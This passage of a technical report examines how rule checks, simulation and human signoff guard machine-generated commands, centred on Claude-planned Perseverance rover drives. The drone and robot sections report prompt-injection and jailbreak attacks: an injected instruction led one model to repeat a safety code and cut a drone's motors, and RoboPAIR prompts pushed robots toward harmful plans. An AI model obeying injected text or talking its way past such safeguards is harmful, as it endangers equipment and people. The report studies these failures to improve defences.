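# Rules, Simulation and Human Signoff Before Machine-Generated Commands Reach Physical Systems

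## How a command reaches a machine, shown on an AI-planned rover drive

Spacecraft, chemical plants and factory robots act on instructions that somebody wrote earlier, often somewhere else. A command sequence is an ordered set of these instructions, usually with times or conditions attached. A bad sequence can wreck equipment that nobody can reach or replace, so operators have developed ways to check sequences before a machine acts on them. They check the sequence against written rules and test it in simulation, and then somebody with the authority decides whether to release it. Many machines also have their own limits, which stop an action if it starts to go wrong.

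Most of this practice was developed for commands written by people or by planning programs built for a single job. General-purpose AI models have now begun to write command sequences too. It is largely unknown how well the old checks protect the machine when such a model writes the commands and nobody can undo the action. Two short rover drives on Mars in December 2025 provide some first evidence.

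### The drives of December 2025

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) operates Perseverance, a car-sized rover that landed in Jezero crater on Mars in February 2021. On 8 December 2025 the rover drove 210 metres, and two days later another 246 metres, on routes laid out by Claude, a general-purpose AI model from Anthropic. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), these were the first AI-planned drives on another world.

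Claude planned the drive by choosing waypoints, the fixed locations at which the rover takes up a new set of instructions. Human "rover planners" had done that job for the previous 28 years, usually placing waypoints no more than 100 metres apart. Between waypoints the rover steers itself with AutoNav, its onboard navigation software, so Claude did not steer.

Claude used high-resolution images from HiRISE, a camera on a satellite orbiting Mars, and slope data from digital elevation models. JPL reports that it identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that JPL engineers set the job up in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. A single prompt was not enough, so they first gave the model data and experience from years of driving the rover.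 Claude then built a path from ten-metre segments, criticised its own route and revised the waypoints. It wrote the result in Rover Markup Language, an XML-based language that dates from the Mars Exploration Rover mission.

Claude was the generator here, a deliberately neutral term for whatever writes the command sequence, whether a person, a planning program or an AI model. Human rover planners write in the same markup language, so later checks receive the same kind of file whether Claude or a person wrote it.

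The model's criticism of its own route is part of drafting, not a gate, which is a check that a command sequence must pass before anyone releases it for execution. The self-criticism may well have improved the route, but Claude was looking at the same overhead images both times, so it could not catch something that turned out to be missing from them.

### The gates, and what the engineers changed

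JPL put the draft through two checks, a simulation that the Perseverance team uses every day and a review by the engineers. JPL calls the simulation a digital twin, which here means that it models one particular machine and is updated to match that machine's recorded state.

JPL and Anthropic both mention that the simulation covered more than 500,000 variables, but they describe its purpose differently. JPL writes that the engineers wanted to ensure that the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software, and that the variables were telemetry, the readings that a spacecraft reports about itself. Anthropic writes that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. One simulation can do both, but passing the first check doesn't guarantee a safe route, because the flight software can accept a file that sends the rover into a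 sand dune. The number of variables also doesn't show which errors the simulation would have caught. If a ripple is missing from the simulated terrain, tracking more variables won't reveal it.

The engineers then compared the plans with ground-level pictures from the rover's cameras, which Claude had not received. Part of the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. The ground-level pictures showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital ones, and the rover drivers split the route more finely there than Claude had. Anthropic gives this as an example of the "minor changes" the plans needed.

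JPL's press release describes a route created "without the input of human route planners", by an AI that used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on. Taken literally, both claims conflict with the story of the corridor. Most likely, JPL was describing the draft and the orbital data, while Anthropic was describing the file that went to Mars. Anthropic's version deserves more weight here, since a company has little reason to invent a correction to its own product.

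The decision to send the edited plan was a signoff, meaning a recorded decision to release a command, made by a person with the authority to do so. Anthropic describes the simulation before the edits. If events happened in that order, the rover received a slightly different sequence from the one tested, unless the engineers ran the simulation again. Neither account mentions a second run. The difference probably did not matter for a small refinement in one corridor, but operators can easily send a plan that differs from the one they checked without meaning to.

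Nobody knows whether the unedited route would have harmed the rover, because the rover never drove it. If the route would have put the wheels into the ripples, approving it would have been a false pass, which is a harmful or mistaken command that a gate lets through. If AutoNav would have driven through the corridor without trouble, rejecting the draft outright would have been a false block, which is an acceptable command that a gate stops. The engineers changed the draft and sent it. Reviewers often do this, and it leaves no clean record of whether the original draft was good enough.

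Operators usually fear a false pass more than a false block. *Command Errors*, a set of notes on spacecraft ground systems, says that a command error can cause anything from a missed observation to the loss of the mission, so ground checks lean towards caution. As a result, they raise many false alarms. Operators must review these and mark most as harmless, and in time they stop looking closely. The notes give an example from the Curiosity rover. Around an upgrade of its flight software, a check warned that sequences had the wrong software version. The warning was false at first, but it became true when the team switched the software over. An operator who had learned to dismiss it would have let a real error through. Too many false blocks therefore make false passes more likely.

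### Driving out of reach

Once the commands had left Earth, the engineers could do very little about them. Anthropic gives the distance to Mars as 362 million kilometres, which a radio signal crosses in about twenty minutes. The one-way delay varies with the positions of the planets, from roughly 4 to 24 minutes according to *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026).

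On 10 December the rover covered 246 metres in two and a half hours, an average of about 1.6 metres a minute. If an operator with an unbroken link had seen a wheel begin to sink and sent a stop command at once, the picture would have taken twenty minutes to reach the operator and the command twenty minutes to reach the rover. At that average speed, the rover would have driven about 65 metres in those forty minutes, more than six of Claude's ten-metre segments.

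Anything that has to happen faster must therefore happen on the rover. An execution limit is a bound that the machine checks while acting, and crossing it stops or changes the action. A cap on wheel slip would be one example. AutoNav has a related role, steering the rover around obstacles not accounted for in the plan. JPL's map of the 10 December drive shows the route Claude planned and the route the rover took as separate lines. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains that the rover planners replayed the drive afterwards to learn why the rover had chosen one path over others.

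One reason for the caution is that Spirit, an earlier Mars rover, became stuck in soft soil in 2009. Buntz recalls that NASA eventually gave up trying to free it.

### Permission, prediction and intent

It is tempting to say that the drives passed their checks and leave it there. But "checking a command" runs together three questions that need different evidence:

- Is the command permitted?
- What will it do?
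- Is that what we want?

A program can often tell from the file alone whether a command is permitted. *Command Errors* lists the usual tests, which check that the command exists, that it has the right number of arguments, that those arguments are of the right types and within the allowed ranges, and that the mission has approved the command for use. A program can run all of these in moments, and *Command Errors* recommends running them on every file, as early as possible. Rules that depend on circumstances ("don't do X while Y") are harder to check. The program can easily find X but may be unable to check Y. If so, it should report that it can't check Y and hand the question on, rather than force a pass or a fail.

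Testing what a command will do requires either a model of the machine and its surroundings or the machine itself. Engineers can test a spacecraft command on models of the spacecraft's behaviour and resources, on the real flight software, on real flight hardware on the ground, or in flight. Each option is closer to actual operation than the one before, but a trial in flight puts the spacecraft at risk.

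According to *Command Errors*, no fixed list of tests can determine whether the result is what the operators want. Whoever wrote the file has to compare the predicted result with what they intended. For example, a drive command might have a waypoint thirty metres from the rock that the scientists want to study. The command is well formed and breaks no rule, and the simulation correctly shows the rover arriving safely, so only someone who knows about the rock can tell that it is the wrong place.

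This last comparison is harder when an AI generates the commands. A rover planner who writes a sequence knows its purpose, so a surprise in the simulation is a surprise to the person who wrote the commands. When Claude generated the sequence, the JPL team knew the purpose but had not written the commands. The reviewers had to work out what the file would do and judge it against a purpose they had passed on, in part, through prompts and background documents. This is manageable for a route across a few hundred metres of rock, since the purpose can be stated in a sentence and the result shown on a map. It would be much harder for a week of interlocking science activities.

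The checks at JPL cover the three questions of permission, prediction and intent unevenly. Checking compatibility with the flight software is close to a question of permission. Checking projected positions and hazards is prediction, and the engineers' edit in the corridor was mostly prediction too, made with better pictures. Neither account contains much about intent, except that people who knew where the rover was meant to go looked at the route before it went.

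### What two drives leave unknown

The rover completed both drives, which is good evidence that a general-purpose model can produce a usable draft for a machine on another planet, but little evidence of how often it would produce a bad one.

Two successes in two attempts rule out very little. If each drive had a 78 percent chance of failure, two successes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty, so at the usual 95 percent confidence the record excludes only failure rates higher than that. Nobody believes the true rate is near 78 percent, but the reasons for that belief come from outside the two drives. The drives also tested the whole chain of Claude, the simulation, the engineers and AutoNav. Judging Claude alone would require knowing the share of its drafts that contained a serious mistake before anyone corrected them, which JPL and Anthropic have not published. The description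 "only minor changes" covers just two drafts and comes from people who were pleased with them.

Anthropic reports that engineers estimate Claude will halve route-planning time and make the drives more consistent, but this is a forecast. A different AI system on the same rover, an onboard mission planner that NASA gave Perseverance in late 2023, has a measured benefit. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s* (2026) reports a paper's finding that the planner raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10 percent.

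A technical paper by the JPL team could supply the missing figures, but none seems to be available. When Ho, Adang and colleagues needed a source for the Mars drives in November 2026, for *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, they cited the press release, although several of them work at or with NASA's Ames Research Center. Their own design is more cautious. A conventional search algorithm plans the route, and the language model only explains it or reruns the planner on request. They argue that people are more likely to trust a model in that role because it doesn't directly influence the planner's decisions. They also found that 90.9 percent of the assistant's answers were faithful to the planner's output when GPT-5.4 answered and Claude Opus 4.8 judged, and 65.3 percent when the two models swapped roles. Neither figure transfers to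 the Mars drives, because explaining a route is a different task from drafting one. The gap does suggest that such a rate can depend heavily on which model answers and which one judges, which is another reason to want figures for the Mars drives themselves.

The AI-planned drives also do not appear to have become routine. In August 2026, *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) still described AI route preparation as something NASA was testing. Perseverance broke the off-world distance record on 11 October 2026, at 45.22 kilometres. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) credits AutoNav, which the rover has used for more than 90 percent of that distance, and says the waypoints are "selected by rover planners on Earth". The two drives with Claude's waypoints make up about one percent of the total.

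### How often human teams get commands wrong

A missing error rate for the AI would matter less if human teams never erred. They do, and JPL has studied how often.

A command file is a piece of software that operators send to a spacecraft to control it. *Managing the Risk of Command File Errors* (Meshkat and Bryant, 2013) gives JPL's definition of a command file error: an error in a command file that the team sent, an error in the process of developing and delivering one, or the omission of a file that the team should have sent. All three count regardless of what happened to the spacecraft, so a wrong value that did no harm is still a command file error. *Command Errors* uses the same term more narrowly, for a message that the spacecraft rejects, that triggers a fault, that does damage, or that fails to produce the intended behaviour. Error rates based on different definitions are therefore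 not directly comparable.

After command errors on Mars Global Surveyor, Stardust, Mars Odyssey and Genesis, JPL reviewed its whole process for sending commands and adopted nine recommendations. One of the two most important was to give every command a unique and clear identifier. Later missions had lower error rates, according to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2005), though this doesn't prove that the changes caused the drop.

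In *The Art & Science of Managing Command File Errors*, JPL engineer Leila Meshkat compares monthly error counts with monthly records of what each flight team had been doing. Errors had a correlation of 0.57 with the number of files sent and 0.53 with the novelty of the operations, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Operations are novel when they are unfamiliar to the team, as in the first months of a mission or, in an example from NASA's *Europa Clipper Uses New Software Assurance Process*, when a spacecraft is about to hit a comet. The correlations were weaker for the number of individual commands (0.31) and the flight team's general activity (0.22).

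These correlations are moderate, and they overlap because teams tend to send more files in months with more novelty (the two correlate at 0.58). Files and novelty together accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in errors, and all the variables together for about 50 percent. Meshkat cautions that a continuous equation can't properly predict errors, which come in whole numbers, and that the underlying process is random rather than quadratic.

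Meshkat built a simpler tool for flight teams, a spreadsheet called the Sigma Tool. It treats every file sent as one trial with a small probability *p* of error, so a month with *n* files has *np* expected errors, with a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)). The tool raises *p* by half in a month of high novelty. If *p* were 1 percent and the team sent 100 files, for example, it should expect one error, give or take one, so two errors would be no cause for alarm. The tool also guards against reading too much into a long stretch without errors. Meshkat remarks that one such stretch on a project may owe less to the team's skill than to its "commanding so little and so repetitively". Meshkat also describes a statistical test of whether real errors follow this pattern, but the slides do not give its result.

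The figures that come closest to a base rate are from a third piece of the same work, a Bayesian network. This is a model that links possible causes, such as poor training, weak communication or inadequate simulation, to the probability of an error. For one project it gives these probabilities:

| Mission phase | Command error | Mistake | Inadequate software simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.65% | 23.57% | 7% |
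| Early phase or critical events | 1.84% | 26.24% | 10% |
| Cruise | 0.78% | 11.15% | 3% |

**These percentages come from a model of a single project, not from counting errors in files that JPL sent.** The slides don't state the unit, but it is probably "per command file", since the Sigma Tool treats each command file as a trial. Real counts exist for older missions. *Analyzing human errors in flight mission operations* covers 1,580 anomaly reports from the Voyager and Magellan missions between 1977 and 1991, and attributes 38 percent of the errors to people. Without a total of commands sent, that share can't be converted into an error rate per command.

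In the model, a mistake is about fourteen times as likely as a command error, so at least 93 of every 100 mistakes never lead to one. Checking is plausibly part of the reason. But the software simulation is more than three times as likely to be inadequate in early and critical phases as in cruise. If the model is right about this project, the simulation was weakest when errors were most likely.

Nobody can yet say whether Claude drafts commands better or worse than a human rover planner. A fair comparison needs the rate of serious mistakes in drafts from both, and the rate that remains after both sets of drafts have passed the same checks. For human teams, the 1.65 percent figure is a modelled estimate of the second rate only, and the evidence for Claude is limited to two drives. The flawed corridor between the ripples would presumably not count toward a rate measured after review, because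 review caught it before transmission.

Meshkat's two strongest factors, the number of command files and the novelty of operations, give some reason for care in the meantime. Anthropic expects the time Claude saves to go into more drives, which means more command files. Having a model write commands is also at least similar to the unfamiliar operations that JPL counts as novel, although the flight data do not cover that case. By the Sigma Tool's arithmetic, a team that sends twice as many files in a month of high novelty should expect three times as many errors, even if the model drafts as well as the people it replaces.

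## Flight rules, interlocks and formal specifications

A flight rule is a written constraint on what operators may command a spacecraft to do, and under what conditions. Operators write the rules well in advance so that a planner who is short of time can follow a rule instead of working out the danger from scratch.

*Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* (Hayden and Tumer, 2005) describes the rules for docking the Space Shuttle with the International Space Station. Under rule C2-56, as the report summarizes it, a docked "Shuttle must retain sufficient propellant for emergency undocking and de-orbit". Rule C2-104, which covers the approach, requires the station's solar arrays to be out of the shuttle's path and switches on both vehicles to detect contact. Both vehicles then stop controlling their orientation, because a thruster firing at that moment could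 strain the docking mechanism before it is ready.

These rules start from hazards that somebody has thought of, so a hazard that nobody reports leads to no rule. In one of Hayden and Tumer's examples, engineers report that exhaust from the shuttle's thrusters could break a solar array. Mission operations staff respond by adding a step to the procedure (turn the arrays away), a flight rule (verify that they have turned) and crew training (check the arrays before coming within 400 feet).

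### Checking the file

The cheapest checks are static, which means that a program reads the command file without running it. Suppose a rover has a command called TURN_ARM, which takes a joint number from 1 to 5 and an angle from −90 to 90 degrees. The usual static checks would catch these mistakes:

| Line in the file | Check that catches the mistake |
|---|---|
| TURN_AMR 2, 40 | Existence: the rover has no such command |
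| TURN_ARM 2 | Number of arguments: the angle is missing |
| TURN_ARM 2, left | Type: the angle must be a number |
| TURN_ARM 2, 400 | Range: the angle is too large |
| TURN_ARM 2, 40, on a mission that has not approved TURN_ARM | Restricted commands |
| TURN_ARM 2, 40, when the engineer meant joint 3 | None |

People could make most of these checks by eye, but not reliably at the scale of a real mission. According to Tech Briefs, the Mars Exploration Rover team sometimes had to prepare up to 1,500 commands for a single Martian day. Its planning software took command definitions from the mission's dictionary and checked for possible violations of flight and safety rules.

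*Command Errors* describes many flight rules as having the form "Don't execute command X in condition Y". Condition Y is hard to check in advance because it depends on the spacecraft's state at a later time. To check the propellant rule before docking, for example, a program has to forecast how much propellant the approach will use. Onboard autonomy makes such forecasts harder because the spacecraft chooses some of its own actions. When Perseverance steers itself around rocks, nobody on Earth knows in advance exactly where it will be an hour later.

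Such a check therefore needs a third result, "could not determine", for files that contain X when the program can't establish Y. With only two results, it has to count these unknown cases as passes or failures. If 100 files contain X and one will run in condition Y, but the program can't tell which, passing them all produces one false pass and failing them all produces 99 false blocks. The third result doesn't resolve the uncertainty, but the next reviewer can see what to find out.

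Operators could learn to dismiss Curiosity's warning about software versions. A third result, for when the check could not determine which version would be running, would have given them a reason to look up the date of the switch. People who approve actions one by one can fall into a similar habit of not looking closely.

### When the command file is a program

A forbidden action is easy to find in a plain list of commands. If the generator instead writes a program with loops and default settings, the action may not appear on any single line.

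*AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem on the Opentrons OT-2, a laboratory robot that runs Python programs to move liquids with a pipette. The paper defines 22 rules for common experiments. One requires a fresh pipette tip between a DNA sample and the control well that should contain no DNA. A program can break this rule by leaving the tip setting at its default in a loop, even if no line tells the robot to reuse a tip.

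The test set had 24 programs. Setty and colleagues planted one mistake in each of 13, and took the other 11 from Opentrons' tutorials and protocol library as correct examples. Two of those 11 turned out to contain a real tip-reuse error, so there were 15 faulty programs in all. The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2C / (2C + P + B)

C is the number of errors caught, P the number of false passes and B the number of false blocks. Matching the rules against the code as text patterns, with no language model, caught 10 of the 15 errors and falsely passed the other 5. Its score of 0.741 implies two false blocks, since 2C / (2C + P + B) = 20 / (20 + 5 + 2) = 0.741.

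| Checker | F1 | Planted errors caught, of 13 | False blocks, of 9 correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.741 | 9 | 2 |
| Language model only (five models) | 0.789–0.909 | 13 | 3–8 |
| Language model with the rules (same five) | 0.909–0.968 | 13 | 1–3 |

The language models found the errors with or without the rules, but the rules stopped them from flagging good programs. GPT-4o without the rules flagged ten of the eleven supposedly correct programs, which would make it useless as a gate. With the rules, a free open-weight model did as well as the best commercial ones.

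This is good evidence for combining written rules with a model, but the test is small, and each planted mistake broke exactly one of the 22 rules. Setty and colleagues therefore call it a test of rule coverage. It doesn't measure how often the checker would catch a mistake that no rule describes.

### Interlocks

An interlock is a mechanism that makes an action impossible unless stated conditions hold. Railways have used them since the nineteenth century. In a mechanical signal box, one lever moves the points, the movable rails that send a train left or right, and another clears the signal. Metal bars between the levers lock the signal lever until the points are in the right position, and lock the points lever while the signal is clear. Two routes that cross can't both be clear at once. Because the bars physically block the levers, a tired or malicious signaller can't override them by pulling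 harder.

Factories do much the same in software. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that reads sensors, works through its program, sets its outputs and starts again. According to *Towards establishing formal verification and inductive code synthesis in the PLC domain* (2021), it is the most common type of controller in manufacturing and industrial automation. An interlock can be a single line of its program:

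motor_on = start_requested AND guard_closed AND NOT overpressure

A person at a button, a scheduling program or an AI agent can set "start_requested". None of them can set "guard_closed", because that value comes from a switch on the guard. (Plants with serious hazards also have safety instrumented systems, which are separate from the ordinary controls.)

An interlock avoids much of the difficulty with condition Y because it checks Y when somebody requests X. But it protects the machine from a bad request only if every request passes through it and the requester can't also set the conditions.

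A recent drone system meets these requirements only in part. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, built DroneServer, a program that sits between a language model and a drone's autopilot. It checks each command against altitude and speed limits and a geofence, a boundary the aircraft may not cross. In 110 simulated trials, they asked language models to fly a drone to a point 50 kilometres away, far outside the geofence. The models declined in 48 trials. In the other 62, a model sent the command and DroneServer blocked it, so no aircraft crossed the geofence.

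Only those 62 trials tested the geofence, and they all had the same destination. Because the fence is a fixed calculation on a position, repeating them wouldn't reveal a fault that appears only near a corner of the fence, for example. Ramos Silva and Burke also ran 29 attack cases of their own. They fixed the defects that testing uncovered in the safety checks, including an altitude check that could have hidden a breach of the fence.

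Commands that another program sends directly to the autopilot bypass DroneServer and the fence. A railway interlock, by contrast, holds the points themselves, regardless of who pulls the lever.

DroneServer also has a safeguard that the model can satisfy by itself. When a model requests a dangerous action, such as cutting the motors, the server replies with a warning and a one-time code, and it carries out the command if the model repeats the request with the code. Ramos Silva and Burke planted an instruction to cut the motors in the text that the models read, an attack known as prompt injection. Grok 4.20, with its reasoning switched off, returned the code and cut the motors in all ten of its trials, each time with the simulated aircraft on the ground. The safeguard stops accidental requests and forged codes, but it doesn't stop a model that keeps pursuing the action, because the server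 gives that model a valid code.

### Checking the interlock itself

An interlock's logic can also contain mistakes, and testing checks only the inputs someone chose. Model checking explores every state that a mathematical model of the program can reach, sometimes only up to a set number of steps. It either confirms that a stated property holds or returns a counterexample, a series of inputs that violates the property.

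CERN, the particle physics laboratory, uses PLCs in its safety systems and built a model checker for PLC programs. *PLCverif* (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, 2022) reports that CERN began using the tool internally in 2019 and made it open source in 2020.

The same technique can check PLC programs that an AI model writes. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-written programs for physical machines, describes an early example from 2024 called LLM4PLC. It passed errors from a grammar checker, a compiler and a model checker back to the language model, which then tried again. Together with better prompts and extra training, this raised the rate of successful generation from 47 to 72 percent. The language models it used are now long out of date, and the figures don't show how much of the gain came from the model checker. Later systems also run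 the generated code against a simulated plant.

### Rules about order

Some dangers lie in the order of the commands. A rover may need to drive and may need to extend its arm, but it shouldn't drive with the arm out. Linear temporal logic is a notation for rules like this, and it has three operators that matter here:

- G *p* means that *p* is true now and at every later step.
- X *p* means that *p* is true at the next step.
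- *p* U *q* ("*p* until *q*") means that *q* becomes true at some step, and that *p* is true at every step before it.

With → for "if … then" and ¬ for "not", the rule about the arm becomes:

G ( deploy → X ( ¬drive U stow ) )

In words, whenever the rover deploys its arm, from the next step on it must not drive until it stows the arm. Here are two sequences of five commands:

| Step | Sequence A | Sequence B |
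|---|---|---|
| 1 | drive | drive |
| 2 | deploy | deploy |
| 3 | drill | drill |
| 4 | drive | stow |
| 5 | stow | drive |

G requires the part in the outer brackets to be true at all five steps. The "if … then" is automatically true at every step except step 2, because those steps have no "deploy". At step 2 the rover deploys its arm, so the evaluation moves on to step 3.

In sequence A, step 3 is "drill", which is allowed. Step 4 is "drive", but the rover has not yet stowed the arm, so the formula is false and the gate blocks the sequence. In sequence B, step 3 is also "drill", but step 4 is "stow", which ends the restriction, so the drive at step 5 is allowed and the sequence passes. The two sequences contain the same five commands, so checking each command separately could not distinguish them.

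*Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023), an early study of such rules for AI-driven robots, attributes the logic's appeal to its expressive power and unambiguous meaning. It also cites earlier work that used a variant of the logic for PLCs.

Designers can't write every formula in advance, because a robot in an unfamiliar building needs formulas about rooms and people they have never seen. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that uses a language model to write them. The model starts with three rules in plain English: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. It combines these with the robot's current map to write formulas about particular places, such as "never go to region 3". The model doesn't see the user's messages, so they can't lead it to write weaker formulas.

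A conventional program then turns the formulas into an automaton, a set of states with a rule for moving between them. It runs the robot's plan through the automaton one action at a time. If the plan ends in an acceptable state, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the program substitutes a plan that satisfies the formulas.

Ravichandran and colleagues tried to make a simulated robot do seven harmful things, including blocking an emergency exit and running into a person. They used ten phrasings of each request in three kinds of environment, for 210 trials per attack method. With prompts from RoboPAIR, a program that searches for ways around a model's safety training, the unguarded robot carried out 92.3 percent of the harmful plans. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3 percent, or 5.2 percent when the attacker could see its internal state. It let through all the safe tasks, and on a real wheeled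 robot none of the 35 harmful requests succeeded.

Ravichandran and colleagues also proved that the plan RoboGuard releases always satisfies the formulas, so they trace the remaining failures to the formulas. In some trials, the language model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step, the share of successful attacks in one set of environments rose from 4.3 to 12.8 percent, even though the plan-checking program was unchanged.

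### "It satisfies the rules, so it is safe"

A proof can show that a command satisfies the formal rules, but concluding that the command is safe also requires three things the proof doesn't establish. The rules must cover every danger that matters, their formal version must mean what people intended, and the state that the check reads must be the machine's true state.

#### Are the rules complete?

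RoboGuard did much worse when other researchers chose the hazards. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested it on 230 robot tasks, and it authorised 39 percent of the unsafe commands. In a separate simulation it authorised 28 of 30 hazardous tasks. It failed on every task that was hazardous because information was missing. For example, a request to bring somebody a bottle breaks no rule, but the robot has no information about what is in the bottle.

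Obi and colleagues wrote these tests and were promoting a rival system. They also applied RoboGuard's rules to commands, whereas its designers built it to check plans. Still, Li and colleagues found similar weaknesses on another benchmark, where RoboGuard cut RoboPAIR's success rate only from 81 to 31 percent and an attack called conceptual deception still succeeded 94 percent of the time. The original 2.3 percent is therefore best read as a result for seven kinds of misbehaviour under three rules that suited them.

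The rival system, SafeGate, reads plain English and looks for hazards before it applies any rules. A language model lists what could go wrong given the task, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. SafeGate then tries to match each hazard to a condition in a library of human-written safety conditions. It rejects a command if nothing can prevent a severe hazard. If a hazard has no match in the library, or if critical information is missing, it defers to a person, which is equivalent to the "could not determine" result described earlier.

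SafeGate authorised none of the 100 unsafe commands and 77 of the 83 safe ones. GPT-4o with a single prompt also authorised none of the unsafe commands, but only about half of the safe ones. SafeGate did worse than GPT-4o on ambiguous commands, where the right response was to defer and ask. It deferred on 28.3 percent of them, compared with 91.3 percent for GPT-4o.

Zero errors in 100 is also consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3 percent, even if real commands resemble the ones in the test. The search for hazards does not make the rules complete, because SafeGate has nothing to match against its library if the language model fails to identify a hazard.

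#### Do the formulas mean what people intended?

The sequence drive, deploy, drill, photograph, transmit obeys the English rule about the rover's arm, because the rover never drives with its arm out. But the formula is false for this sequence, because "until" requires the rover to stow the arm at some point, and it never does. The sequence satisfies the formula under a weaker "until" that drops this requirement. Which version is right depends on whether a plan may end with the arm out, which is unclear from the English sentence.

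Engineers can also set a safety limit at the wrong value. Hayden and Tumer describe an engine burn on NEAR, a mission to the asteroid Eros. The spacecraft's software aborted the burn because the normal jolt of the engine starting exceeded a limit on sideways acceleration, which engineers had set too low for that spacecraft. The unnecessary abort caused harm because the abort script lacked a command, and the spacecraft tumbled and wasted fuel.

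A checker can also return a correct result for the wrong property. Li and colleagues describe a benchmark of PLC programs, some with a planted fault that kept the program from ever finishing. The faulty programs would have passed a check of the most obvious property, that a valve stays safe.

Language models used to be poor at this kind of translation. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could turn descriptions of simple tasks into PDDL, a language for stating a starting situation and a goal. A conventional planning program then finds the actions that lead from one to the other. The study compared the meaning of each file with that of a correct one, allowing for different ways of writing the same problem. Of the files GPT-4o wrote, 96.1 percent had valid syntax and 94.4 percent were solvable, but only 24.8 percent described the right problem.

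A file is "solvable" if the planner can find any plan for it. If the user wants the red block on the blue one but the file has them the other way round, the planner will produce a valid plan for the wrong tower. About 70 of every 100 files had an error of this kind, which a solvability check can't detect.

Newer results are much better, though they come from an easier task. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six models from 2025 a set of 90 goals for testing video games, and the models translated 92 to 96 percent of them correctly. The models had to write only the goal, while Planetarium also required the starting situation, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

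Half of the 90 goals could not be expressed with the definitions supplied, and the correct response was to say so. Each model still wrote a formal goal for between two and four of these 45. An earlier prompt had led to many more such errors, which Balyo and colleagues reduced by adding examples of why a goal might be inexpressible. The remaining errors are hard to spot because the output looks like any other valid goal.

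#### Is the observed state true?

RoboGuard writes its formulas from the robot's map, so it can't protect a person who isn't on the map. In one trial on the real robot, Ravichandran and colleagues had the planner try to find and hit somebody. At first the map showed no people, and RoboGuard let the robot explore. The robot's camera and software then recognised a person in time for RoboGuard to write a new formula and stop the robot from approaching.

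DroneServer sensibly refuses commands that start a movement when the drone's position data are out of date, but still accepts commands that bring the aircraft back or land it. The rule does not help when the data are recent but wrong, and Ramos Silva and Burke state that their safety results assume correct data.

Even when a computer follows a reasonable rule exactly, recent but wrong data can cause a failure. Mars Polar Lander's computer was supposed to shut down the engine once a sensor on the landing gear detected the ground. According to Hayden and Tumer, the jolt of the legs unfolding triggered the sensor early, and the engine stopped 40 metres above the surface of Mars. Checking the altitude, or whether the legs were still unfolding, could have prevented the loss. The lander carried a radar altimeter, but the shutdown rule did not use it.

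## Simulating a command sequence before release

A simulated landing could have exposed the flaw in Mars Polar Lander's shutdown rule if it had included the jolt of the legs unfolding. A simulation can show what a command will do, but only for the parts of the machine and its surroundings that it models.

### From a simple model to the real machine

Suppose an industrial robot arm has two links, 0.5 and 0.4 metres long, so its gripper can reach at most 0.9 metres from the shoulder. A program commands the gripper to move to x = 0.8, y = 0.6. The command exists, both arguments are numbers, and both lie within the allowed range of −0.9 to 0.9, so the command passes the static checks. But the target is √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1 metre from the shoulder, so the arm can't reach it. To detect this, the checking program needs a model of the arm. On a rover, the checking program also has to predict where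 the preceding drive will end, because that determines what the arm can reach.

A geometric model like this costs very little to run. More expensive simulations reveal further problems:

| What the engineers run | A problem that cheaper checks miss |
|---|---|
| A model of the machine's behaviour | The target is out of the arm's reach |
| A model of its resources as well | The battery runs low, or the data storage fills up, before the last command |
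| The real flight software, on a computer on the ground | The software handles a command differently from how the modellers expected |
| Real hardware in a testbed | A sensor responds late, or two parts don't work together |
| The vehicle itself | The wheels sink in this particular sand |

Planners can see resource predictions while they are still writing commands. According to Tech Briefs (2013), the Curiosity rover's planners used a sequence editor with a live connection to SEQGEN, a modelling program, to see the predicted time, power and temperature for their commands.

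Behaviour and resource models rely on an engineer's understanding of the flight software, which may be mistaken. Running the real software removes that source of error. Tech Briefs gives this as the advantage of a test environment that ran the Mars Exploration Rovers' actual guidance code instead of a model of it. NASA (2019) describes simulating a whole spacecraft on a laptop. The simulation runs the delivered flight software unchanged, while other programs imitate the flight computer, sensors and actuators.

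A real sensor may not behave the way the programmer of a simulated one expects. Engineers therefore used Perseverance's own processors and sensors before launch to rehearse its landing, a sequence of about 27,000 actions and calculations in a little over seven minutes, according to *NASA's Mars 2020 rover is put to the test* (2019).

Operators can limit the risk of a trial on the vehicle by releasing a new capability in stages. Verma, Maimone and colleagues report in *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020 Robotic Operations* that Perseverance's drivers did this with AutoNav. The drivers first had the rover map sand ripples with AutoNav's terrain software to check the maps' quality, and released the full navigation capability later.

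Some faults still turn up only in operation. After Perseverance unexpectedly rebooted during a drive, investigators found a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which two parts of a program happen to run. JPL designed its everyday simulator to give the same result each time for the same inputs. That makes results easier to compare, but repeating a run is unlikely to reveal a race condition.

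### SSim, the rover planners' simulator

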